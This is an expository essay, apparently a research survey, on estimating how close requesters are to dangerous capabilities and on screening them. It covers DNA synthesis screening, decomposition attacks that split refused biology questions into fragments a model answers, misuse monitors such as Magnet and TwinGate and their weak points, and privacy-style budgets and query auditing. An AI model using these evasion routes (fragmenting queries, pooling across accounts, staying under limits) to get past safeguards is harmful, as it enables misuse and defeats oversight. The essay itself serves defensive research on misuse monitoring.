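Even with the right target, a dependency graph may have gaps. An overlooked obstacle makes requesters look closer to success than they are, while an overlooked route makes them all look further away, as the potter would to someone who didn't know about the supplier. A screener can ask several specialists to draw the graph independently and compare the results, but they may all miss the same route.

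A precise description of the target can be hazardous. Egert quotes al-Qaeda's deputy leader as writing that "the enemy drew our attention" to biological weapons by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and a general warning was enough to create it. A complete dependency graph would be far more hazardous because it would list the routes and obstacles, and could serve as a plan.

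A screener therefore has reasons to keep the target vague and reasons to make it exact. A vague target such as "anything that could cause an epidemic" reveals nothing, but two screeners could score the same result against it quite differently. An exact target allows consistent scores, but the screener has to keep it secret, so outsiders can't check whether it is right.

### DNA synthesis screening

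Companies that make DNA to order have an easier version of this problem. Many compare each order with a database of *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code associated with known hazards. These sequences can be written as text, so a computer can search for them, and the company doesn't have to estimate what the customer knows or believes.

Chan and colleagues recommend that the companies assess related orders together, keep secure records of what they have made, and share information, because no single company can see everything a customer has bought. They also want companies to verify who their customers are, and manufacturers to build screening into machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

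Secrecy is also less of an obstacle here, because the list can be exact without being public. A system called SecureDNA compares a customer's order with a controlled database without revealing the order or the database to the other side.

The policy still has gaps because companies' practices vary considerably and a list of known hazards doesn't cover unknown ones. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend checking what a sequence is likely to do as well as whether it resembles something on the list. Checking what a sequence will do is harder, because a computer can compare two sequences exactly but can only predict what a new one will do. Like breakout time, synthesis screening concerns material, and a customer who receives the DNA still needs the skill and equipment to use it.

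Experimental results are harder to check in this way. A company can compare several orders with a known sequence to see how much of it they cover, but a screener of experiments has no complete list of dangerous findings to compare results with.

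## Whether a screener can estimate closeness

Without a complete list of dangerous findings, a screener can still try to estimate how near a requester has come to one particular capability. There are three main ways to do this. The screener can test a stand-in requester on the target with and without the results, mark off on a dependency graph the pieces that the requester has obtained, or ask a model to judge the whole record. (The record is the part of the history that the screener can see.)

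### Testing a stand-in requester

Suppose the potter has been sending fragments of old pots to a laboratory, and a screener wants to know how near she is to identifying the minerals in the lost glaze. The screener could proceed like this:

1. Choose a model that knows about as much as she does, and ask it 50 times to name the minerals without showing it any results. It is right 5 times.
2. Show the model the record of her analyses and ask another 50 times. It is right 35 times.
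3. Repeat the test with an unrelated record of the same length, to check that the improvement comes from what the analyses contain.
4. Before approving another analysis, add each result it might produce to the record and test again.

The final score of 70 per cent estimates closeness, at least for this one box of the graph. The rise of 60 points estimates how much the results contributed. IIL makes the same comparison in terms of confidence.

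The screener needs a correct answer to mark against. If the target is dangerous, the screener has to hold the dangerous answer, and the stand-in produces another copy of it each time it succeeds. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but only test whether the stand-in recognises the answer. Written answers are more realistic, but somebody has to grade them. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried having a model do the grading and concluded that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. The difficulties they list include writing a marking scheme that handles the sequence of steps.

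The choice of stand-in can also spoil the estimate. A model that can already name the minerals won't improve by reading the record, and neither will one that can't interpret a chemical analysis, so both would show no progress where the potter made a lot. A model that refuses dangerous questions is also a poor stand-in because its refusals look like ignorance. Testing several models of different ability at least gives a range of estimates, but even if all of them fail, a clever potter might still work out the answer.

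### Questions that can show progress

The questions also have to be of the right difficulty. *Item response theory*, which testing bodies use for examinations such as the GRE, relates a test-taker's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose a set of results raises a stand-in's ability by one unit. How much of that gain a test of 50 questions picks up depends on where the stand-in started.

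| Chance per question before | Chance after | Extra correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 73% | 11.6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.3 |

The stand-in has learned the same amount in each row, but only the middle row would show it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* likewise notes that a question nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, does little to tell models apart.

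Many of the existing biology questions now have this problem. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report from August, used item response theory to study what newer models can do that older ones could not. They found that many tasks no longer separate the models, and that the recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that still do and that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. A screener would compare one model with and without a record rather than different generations of models, but the arithmetic is the same. A screener who tested a current model on the easier questions would probably see no change, whatever the requester had learned.

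Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have quickly reached the top of every publicly described biorisk benchmark, including those meant to measure practical laboratory skill. It adds that these tests leave out so much of the complexity of real work that nobody can be certain what the high scores imply.

Item response theory also has limits here. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. The simple formula also assumes that every question measures the same single ability. The research institute Ai2 built a tool called BenchMIRT because questions in one benchmark can depend on different abilities, and an average score hides this. A stand-in might score higher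 because the record contains hazardous knowledge, or just because a question rewards careful reading.

### A weak model with help from a strong one

Brown and colleagues selected the 50 harder biology questions in BSD (Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses) from 4,800 questions that a model had rewritten from WMDP. They kept the 4,042 questions that three strong models answered the same way, then the 1,227 of those that safety-trained models refused to answer. Finally, they kept only the questions that weak models got wrong in at least four runs out of five. This left the 50 questions, on which the weak models had plenty of room to improve.

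BSD's uplift score is

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of questions in set $T$ that an attacker answers correctly with the guarded model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model answers correctly alone. When the weak model pools the guarded model's answers, it stands in for the attacker, and comparing the two shares tests it before and after it gets help.

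The trained weak model answered 50.6 per cent correctly by putting separate questions to GPT-5, while GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent correctly when asked directly. But the score measures uplift over the weak model alone, which did roughly as well as guessing (25 per cent if there are four options), so the uplift was about 26 points.

Brown and colleagues also checked where the gain came from. GPT-5 answered 48.3 per cent of the separate questions, although it refused nearly all the originals. On WMDP questions, which models answer freely, splitting the question up lowered the score. The gain on the harder questions therefore came from GPT-5's answers and not just from more computing time. The estimate is rough, because sampling only 50 questions gives a score near 50 per cent a standard error of about 7 points.

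### Marking off pieces on a dependency graph

If specialists have drawn a dependency graph in advance, a screener can use it to keep a checklist for each requester. Whenever a result comes back, an assessor permanently marks the pieces of knowledge it supplies. The screener then works out what else the requester can reach by adding any piece whose requirements are all met, and repeating until nothing more can be added. The estimate of closeness is what the requester still lacks on the easiest route.

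As with the four-share secret, counting the pieces can give a warning where leakage gives none.

The joint requirements in the graph matter most when people pool what they have. Suppose one potter has only the glaze mixture, and another has only a kiln and the knowledge to fire it. They can make the pot together but not separately. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general version: two AI agents that can't reach any forbidden capability separately may reach one when they combine what they have. A diagram whose arrows each mean "this piece alone is enough for that one" can't show this danger. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known of the effect, and that his contribution is to work it out for AI systems. His method finds everything a system can reach from the pieces it has and everything one step away. It runs quickly even on a large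 graph.

In 900 recorded tasks that AI systems had carried out with several tools, Spera found joint requirements in 42.6 per cent. These were ordinary software tasks, so the figure doesn't show how common such requirements are in dangerous research. (Spera works for a company that has a provisional patent on the method.)

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) is a working version of the checklist for AI services. Isak and Dressman first had AI agents attempt two harmful tasks, an email scam and an improvised weapon. The attempts succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time when a single request contained every part of the task, and 37.4 per cent of the time when each part went to a fresh session. The detector therefore keeps one list for each user across all sessions. A model reads only the AI system's output in each session, not the user's requests or stated aims, and marks which of the components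 chosen by experts appeared. Magnet flags the user once the list contains a preset fraction of the components of any attack.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were correct, and recall is the share of attacks the method flagged. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1.

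| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judge the 20 most suspicious messages together | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet's checklist | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions produces a large and convincing gain. Magnet's lead over the other method that does this is too small to be convincing, because three points of recall amount to only about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. In a separate robustness test, Magnet's recall stayed between 62 and 73 per cent, while the 20-message method's recall varied from 43 to 71 per cent.

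The definition of success makes these results hard to interpret as a measure of closeness, because the test mostly shows that one model's checklist agrees with another's. Isak and Dressman counted an attempt as successful when a model judged that the attempt had produced at least half the items on a marking scheme. They describe the 50 per cent threshold and the equal weighting of items as conventions.

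Having half the items on a checklist may not show how close someone is to finishing, because some items are much easier to get than others. If the potter's list of eight items included clay, water, a bucket and a brush, every potter would have half of it. Estimates of the probability, time and cost of getting each missing piece would help, but specialists would have to supply them. A tick is also a crude way to record an experimental result. If an analysis makes it 60 per cent likely that the glaze contains a certain mineral, the assessor has to either tick that piece or leave it blank.

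Isak and Dressman also point out that the method finds only attacks whose components an expert has listed in advance.

### Judging the whole record

The easiest method is to give a model the whole record and a description of what counts as harmful, then ask it to rate how suspicious the record is. The screener chooses a threshold and sends any record that scores above it to a person. Nobody has to draw a graph or supply a correct answer, and the model might notice a danger that no specialist listed. But the score has no natural unit, so an 8 out of 10 does not mean that a requester needs two more results or has an 80 per cent chance of success.

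AUC is the usual measure of how well such scores work. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Brown and colleagues used AUC to compare several methods for detecting the decomposition attacks in BSD.

They first tested single prompts, where a standard safety classifier had an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised this to 0.76. Next they tested a window of each user's most recent queries, always fewer than 100, which worked well when about half of the queries were harmful but poorly when few were. They then tried a buffer that keeps the 30 most suspicious queries, however old, from a history of up to 400. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller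 trained classifier. Even with the buffer, false alarms increased considerably when only a small share of queries were harmful.

These users were simulated, and each one's history was a random sample of fragments. A "harmful" fragment came from a BSD question and a "safe" one from a WMDP question. The judge therefore had to notice that a user's queries were of a suspicious type, but not work out whether the queries together served a harmful goal.

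*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) goes further and doesn't separate requests by user at all. It uses a small model trained to convert each request into a list of numbers, so that requests serving the same harmful aim get similar lists. It compares each new request with earlier ones from all users and blocks it if it is close enough to any of them. A second model detects near-repeats of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict as before, which reduces false alarms on common questions.

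TwinGate was tested on harmful aims that were not in its training data. It blocked at least one request for more than 76 per cent of these aims, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. A monitor that checked a window of recent requests had false alarms on more than 10 per cent. TwinGate cut the success rate of a simulated attack from about 99 per cent to 9 per cent, or to 18 per cent at most when the attacker knew exactly how TwinGate worked.

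Sun and colleagues count false alarms per request, but a screener of people also needs to know how many requesters trigger at least one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent per request, someone who makes 100 harmless requests has an 18 per cent chance of triggering at least one, if the errors are independent.

TwinGate also doesn't estimate closeness. It blocks a request after one related earlier request, whether the requester needs two pieces or twenty. In one test the first block came on average at request 2.65, so the requester had usually already received one or two answers. When Sun and colleagues set TwinGate to block only after three related requests, it caught 51 per cent of the aims instead of 77 per cent.

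More monitors of this kind have appeared since. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a conversation in order and infers what the user is working towards. According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), THRD gives older turns less weight, and another monitor, TurnGate, blocks the earliest turn that would make the harm possible. Discounting old turns is reasonable for judging what a conversation is now about, but it is a mistake for measuring closeness, because a written result from last year is as useful as one from this morning. *Cognitive Firewall* also cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk of each turn can't be enough, and for the four-share secret that average would be zero.

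The most thorough comparison so far is *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026), which tested 17 versions of such monitors on about 6,200 records of AI agents at work. It measured whether each monitor raised an alarm and when it first did so. To count as well timed, the alarm had to come after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than when the agent carried out the overall goal.

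With false alarms limited to 10 per cent of harmless records, most of the monitors flagged between 78 and 96 per cent of the decomposition attacks, but only 14 to 50 per cent of the attacks triggered a well-timed alarm. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. The timing figures are slightly too high because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold using the test records. When they set the threshold beforehand, one monitoring model's scores fell by about 12 points on average.

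A screener may want an early alarm, but a score that measured closeness would rise as the attack progressed and let the screener choose how early to act. These monitors seem instead to react to how harmful a request sounds. Pramod and colleagues tested this with copies of the records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitors that were supposed to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these copies on most models, although the requester had got nothing harmful from the agent.

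Even the correct timing is uncertain. AI raters decided which message began the harm in each decomposition attack, and different models labelling the same 40 records picked the same message only 67.5 per cent of the time.

None of these tests used real experimental results. BSD consists of multiple-choice questions, TwinGate's requests are synthetic text, and models wrote the tool outputs in Pramod and colleagues' records. The tests also didn't compare estimates of closeness with how much work a requester actually had left. Researchers could do this with the notebooks of a project that solved a harmless problem. They would give each method the first ten results, then the first twenty, and so on. Each time, the method would estimate how much work remained, and the researchers would check the estimate against the rest of the notebooks. The notebooks would have to be unpublished, because a model's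 training data might otherwise include the project's outcome.

### What has to be true for the estimate to work

To estimate closeness well enough to act on it, a screener must see the relevant history, know what the requester knew at the start, be able to work out how the findings combine, and make few enough mistakes. A single laboratory that studies a known danger has a fair chance of meeting all four conditions, but a public AI service with millions of users does not.

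All three methods underestimate a requester who has results from elsewhere, and nobody can tell from the record that those results are missing. A laboratory whose instruments log every result at least has a complete record of its own experiments. An AI service has to decide which sessions belong to the same person, and Magnet and BSD both assume that each person uses only one account. TwinGate avoids this assumption by comparing everyone's requests, but it may link strangers who are interested in the same subject. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a service that can't link the records of people who pool their answers can't reliably stop them without also refusing too many legitimate requests.

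Starting knowledge matters just as much, because a novice and an expert can have the same record. Estimating closeness twice, once for a novice and once for an expert, is more useful than assuming that everyone is an expert, which would make nearly everyone look close. If both estimates lead to the same decision, the screener doesn't need to know which the requester is.

A screener can estimate closeness most easily when the requester is an AI system. The screener can then test a copy of the requester before and after the copy reads the results, so the stand-in matches the requester. The copy would need the same tools and stored notes as the original, and it could still do worse on the test than the original would in real work.

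How well each method combines findings depends on who or what combines them. A dependency graph contains only the combinations that specialists thought of. A stand-in can find new ones, but only within the limits of its ability. In BSD, the same weak model did better after training in how to split up questions, so estimates of what a requester can learn will probably rise as stand-ins improve. Screeners can check a method with harmless puzzles, such as hiding the two coin flips among fifty unrelated results and seeing whether the method recognises that the requester now knows whether the coins match. A method needs to pass such tests, but it could still miss other combinations, because the tests cover only those the screener already understands.

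The last premise is the hardest to meet on a large service, because malicious requesters are rare. Suppose one requester in 100,000 is malicious, and a screener flags 90 per cent of malicious requesters and 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 10 million requesters, the numbers are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Legitimate (9,999,900) | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

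The screener raises about 1,100 false alarms for each true one. To reduce that to one false alarm per true one, it would have to flag no more than about one legitimate requester in 111,000.

If one requester in 100,000 were malicious, the published detectors would raise thousands of false alarms for each true one. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rarer in the real world than in a benchmark, so they report results at a fixed rate of false alarms. At their limit of 10 per cent, even the monitor that caught 96 per cent of attacks would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. Magnet's precision of about 95 per cent comes from a test set that deliberately included many attacks. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet flagged about 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones, which would mean about 4,800 false alarms for each true one.

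A second check on everyone flagged would help. If it also caught 90 per cent of malicious requesters and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, the ratio would fall from 1,100 to about 12. But the screener would then catch 81 of the 100 malicious requesters instead of 90. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same record. A check based on something else, such as who the requester is and where they work, would be closer to independent.

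The ratio matters less when there are few requesters. A committee that screens 200 people a year with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag two of them, and could talk to both. But if one requester in 100,000 is malicious, the committee would meet one about every 500 years, so it could not learn from experience whether its method catches them.

Better estimates of closeness wouldn't remove these false alarms, because they wouldn't measure intent. If 1 per cent of requesters are legitimate specialists who already have nearly everything a dangerous capability requires, a perfect measure of closeness would flag all of them. It would correctly rate a virologist who has spent twenty years working on a dangerous virus as close, even if she meant no harm.

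## Running totals, limits and refusals

If a screener could reliably measure what each requester has learned, it could keep a running total for each requester, update it with every new result, and stop when the total reached a limit. Organisations that hold personal data already do something similar, using well-developed mathematics.

### Differential privacy

A hospital wants to let researchers ask how many of its 100,000 patients have various conditions, without exposing any one patient. Exact totals would let someone work out whether Ann has diabetes by asking how many patients have it just before and just after the hospital adds her record.

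*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding a random error to every answer. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two databases $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible answers,

$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can affect the answer, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. For a count, the hospital can set $\delta$ to zero and draw the error from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution. The average size of the error is then $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the average error is 100 patients, which is small in a count of 20,000, and changing Ann's record makes any given answer at most about 1 per cent more likely. NIST, the US standards institute, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have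 used the method successfully.

The definition applies regardless of what the researcher already knows. One answer changes someone's odds on Ann having diabetes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever those odds were and even if they know every other record. With IIL, the same answer can leak very different amounts to requesters with different starting beliefs.

The guarantees also add up. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two standard rules. Under basic composition, the values of $\varepsilon$ simply add. Under advanced composition, $k$ answers with $\delta = 0$ have a total of

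$$k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1) + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k \ln(1/\hat\delta)}$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the chance of failure that the hospital accepts for the whole series. Here are the totals for 1,000 questions at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure in the last row.

| | Total $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.01 | 1.01 times |
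| 1,000 questions, basic rule | 10 | 22,026 times |
| 1,000 questions, advanced rule | 1.76 | 5.8 times |

The advanced rule gives a much smaller total because the random errors partly cancel. Some answers make it look more likely that Ann has diabetes and others less likely. Both rules hold even if the researcher picks each question after seeing the earlier answers.

### Odometers and filters

Both rules assume that the number of questions and the $\varepsilon$ of each are fixed in advance, but researchers decide as they go. If a researcher keeps asking until an answer exceeds some value, for example, nobody can state the total beforehand.

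Rogers and colleagues therefore define two tools. A *privacy odometer* gives a running upper bound on the privacy lost so far, and a *privacy filter* stops the questions before the loss exceeds a preset budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and a researcher has asked 60 questions, each with a privacy loss of 0.01. Under the basic rule, the odometer reads 0.6. The filter would then block a more precise answer that adds 0.5 to the loss, but allow one that adds 0.4.

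With the basic rule, both tools work by simple addition. With the advanced rule, Rogers and colleagues show that putting the actual number of questions into the formula afterwards can give a total that is too low, because a researcher who sees the answers can stop just when they happen to have been unusually revealing. A filter can handle this with somewhat larger constants in the formula. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for checking privacy in programs, calls the difference slight. An odometer has to be right at every possible stopping point, so in some cases it must give a looser limit. The limit is looser by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{\log\log n}$ for a database of $n$ records, which is 1.6 for the hospital, ignoring constants. Research continues on how much the freedom to choose when to stop weakens these limits, for example in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026).

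A requester who chooses each experiment based on the last result is in the same position as the researcher. The mathematics of privacy shows that accounting is still possible when choices are made this way, and that enforcing a preset limit can be easier than reporting an accurate total at every moment.

### Information censorship

Glukhov and colleagues propose a similar limit for dangerous knowledge. A defence meets their *$(k, \varepsilon)$-information censorship* condition if $k$ answers together have an expected IIL of at most $\varepsilon$, for any questions the requester asks and any starting beliefs within a given range. (Here $\varepsilon$ is an amount of leakage, not a limit on a ratio of probabilities.) Checking every combination of $k$ questions is impractical, so they limit each answer separately and rely on their composition theorem to bound the total, with the weaknesses already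 described.

To show that a defence can meet the limit for single answers, they adapt *randomised response*, a technique that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. The defence returns the model's real answer with probability $t$, and otherwise a safe reply such as a blank:

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\ 1\right)$$

$L$ is the largest expected IIL that any single answer could have. If only one answer to the forbidden question is dangerous, $L$ is at most 0.37 nats. A fully revealing reply reaches this maximum when the requester starts out 37 per cent confident in the dangerous answer. With a limit of 0.037 nats per answer, the model would then give a real answer to one question in ten.

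If blanks are useless to honest users, the model's average usefulness to them also falls to a tenth wherever the defence operates. Spreading a limit of 0.037 nats over ten answers would reduce $t$ to one in a hundred. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the chance of a real answer can become quite low.

A limit on average leakage also protects less than it seems to. If $t$ is one in ten, a requester who asks the same question ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting the real answer at least once. The expected leakage is 0.24 nats, within the 0.37 allowed for ten answers, but a requester who gets the real answer gets all of it. This defence gives some answers in full and withholds the rest, unlike differential privacy, which adds noise to every answer.

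### What an honest user can still learn

Could a cleverer defence spare honest users? Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every defence that meets the condition for single answers. Let $U$ be the answer to the honest user's question, $D$ the answer to a dangerous question, and $Y$ the reply. Then

$$I(U;Y) \le \varepsilon + H(U \mid D) + I_{\text{harmless}}(D;Y)$$

The left side is how much the user can expect to learn from the reply. The middle term on the right is how uncertain someone who already knew the dangerous answer would still be about the user's question. The last term is like expected IIL but counts the harmless answers to the dangerous question instead of the dangerous ones. An honest user can therefore learn a lot only if the dangerous answer wouldn't settle their question, or if the reply points towards harmless conclusions.

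Suppose a repairer of the lock at the fair asks whether the right setting is odd, because odd settings strain a spring. This question overlaps the target. The stallholder allows 0.1 bits of leakage, and everyone considers the 16 settings equally likely to be right.

- **Every setting is dangerous.** Anyone who knows the setting also knows whether it is odd, so the last two terms are zero. The repairer can learn at most 0.1 bits, roughly enough to go from 50 to 68 per cent sure.
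- **Only settings 1 to 4 are dangerous, because the box is otherwise empty.** A truthful answer now leaks 0.25 bits. The stallholder can give it four times in ten at random, which leaks 0.1 bits and teaches the repairer 0.4 bits on average.

If the repairer asks instead whether the spring is brass or steel, and the setting is unrelated to the material, the middle term is 1 bit. The limit of at least 1.1 bits is then more than the repairer could learn about the material, so it has no effect.

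In the first case the repairer gets almost nothing, although a full answer would have given a player only one of the four bits needed to open the box. A more skilful screener couldn't avoid this without relaxing the limit, because the dangerous answer contains the useful one. The theorem also applies to every dangerous question on the screener's list, and the tightest limit applies, so adding targets can only reduce what honest users may learn. The theorem gives only the maximum they can learn, and they may learn much less under a clumsy defence. A screener of research would also have to guess how strongly the useful and dangerous questions are related.

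### Where the comparison with privacy fails

Differential privacy works so well because the secret and the useful fact are different. NIST (2025) describes it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. *NIST SP800-226 Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) requires a privacy-preserving analysis to reveal useful information about the population. With dangerous knowledge, the general fact may itself be the secret. Suppose a museum has analysed 1,000 pots with the lost glaze, and the potter asks for the average amount of each mineral. Differential privacy would hide the composition of any single pot but still give her the recipe. Adding enough error to hide the recipe would also make the figures useless to the museum's conservators, and other researchers might build on the false numbers.

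The hospital also controls the only copy of its records, so it can keep one running total for the whole database, and researchers who pool their answers cannot learn more than the budget allows. A screener could keep one running total for each target and add every requester's results to it. This would limit what its own requesters could learn by pooling results, but a few curious people could use up the budget for everyone, and someone else could still run the experiment in another laboratory.

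A screener can't give requesters a fresh allowance each month, because they still know what they learned last month. But once a finding is public, withholding it does little to stop anyone who would have found it anyway. If somebody publishes the minerals in the glaze, the museum can stop counting that fact against potters' allowances. The potter who learned it earlier is no further from making the glaze than before, and many others are now closer without having used any of their allowance. Whenever something relevant becomes public, the screener therefore needs to update both its estimates of closeness and how much of the allowance each result uses.

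### When a refusal gives the answer

A refusal can itself reveal a secret. Suppose a requester knows that the largest of three secret numbers, a, b and c, is 9, and asks for the larger of a and b. If the answer is 9, the screener can give it, because c could still be anything up to 9. If the answer is smaller, c must be 9, so the screener refuses to protect c. But the requester can follow the same reasoning and infer from the refusal that c is 9.

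Database researchers call this kind of screening *query auditing*. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example in which one refusal and one answer expose three numbers. Each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. A requester asks for the sum of the first two and is refused, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. The requester then asks for the sum of the second and third and is told it is 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

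A refusal can reveal more than an answer would. In the version of the lock where only settings 1 to 4 are dangerous, telling everyone whether the setting is odd leaks 0.25 bits. A stallholder who answers when the setting is harmless and refuses when it is dangerous leaks 0.5 bits, because each refusal narrows the setting to four possibilities. A laboratory that withholds an experimental result only if it is alarming makes the same mistake, because the requester learns from the refusal that the experiment found something alarming.

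### Simulatable auditing

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, propose a *simulatable* auditor as a remedy. It decides whether to answer a question using only that question and the earlier questions and answers. The requester has this information too and could predict the decision, so they learn nothing new about the data from a refusal.

In the three-number example, such an auditor considers every combination in which the largest number is 9. In some of them, giving the larger of a and b would expose c, so the auditor refuses whatever the actual numbers are. If each number is equally likely to be the largest and there are no ties, two-thirds of these refusals are unnecessary because the answer would have been safe.

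An auditor that refuses whenever an answer could expose someone may never answer at all. If someone asks how many of 100 patients have a condition, for example, an answer of 100 would expose them all, so the auditor would always refuse. Shmatikov points out that this suggests looking at the actual data before refusing, but then refusals leak information again. An auditor can instead refuse only when the earlier answers make exposure likely enough. The requester could calculate that likelihood too, so the refusal reveals nothing new. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another mechanism that avoids leaks through refusals and covers sums, maximums and other aggregates.

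People who screen experiments can largely keep their refusals from revealing results by deciding before anyone runs the experiment, when nobody has the result. This is harder with an AI model that can already produce the answer, because its developers may have trained it to refuse according to how dangerous that answer is, so a refusal could hint at the answer.

Even when the screener decides early, its refusals can reveal information. If its list of targets is secret, a requester can't predict its refusals, so each one suggests that the question is close to something on the list. Publishing the list would make refusals predictable, but would show everyone what to look for. Refusing some harmless requests at random would make each refusal weaker evidence, but would again burden honest users.

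Showing requesters their balance could also be hazardous. If the balance is calculated from a dependency graph and falls sharply after one result, the requester learns which result mattered. A privacy filter doesn't have this problem, because the amount it deducts for each question depends on settings the researcher already knows.

### Fixed limits and human review

A fixed limit is fast and consistent, and requesters can't argue their way past it, but its usefulness depends on what it limits. Suppose the stallholder lets each player have 2 bits of information. A newcomer then has a 1 in 4 chance of opening the box, while a player who has already learned the other 2 bits from a friend is certain to open it. Limiting how close each player can get to opening the box would stop the second player, if the stallholder knew about the friend, but it would also stop legitimate specialists.

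A requester who knows the limit can stop just below it and look for the last piece elsewhere. Synergy can hide their progress until they find that piece, because the results may reveal more together than separately.

The alternative is a threshold at which a person reviews the account. The reviewer can ask what the work is for, check whether the findings are now public, and notice when the score makes no sense. The score can be approximate, since it only has to identify the right cases to review. But review takes time, and if malicious requesters are rare, most of that time goes to false alarms. Requesters can also learn as much from an unusual delay as from a refusal. Reviewers need to see the whole account, or they will judge each request separately, as the stallholder first did. Each approval should set a new threshold for the next review. Otherwise, either every later request will trigger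 a review or none will.

The stallholder could combine review with a limit, calling in a colleague before any test that would bring a player's chance to 1 in 4 and refusing any test that would bring it to 1 in 2. A newcomer would get the first test automatically, the colleague would decide about the second, and nobody could approve the third. The review has to start well below the limit because the later tests raise the chance most.

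A small committee can set a low threshold for review, but a large public AI service has to let software make most of the decisions, so it depends far more on the measurement.
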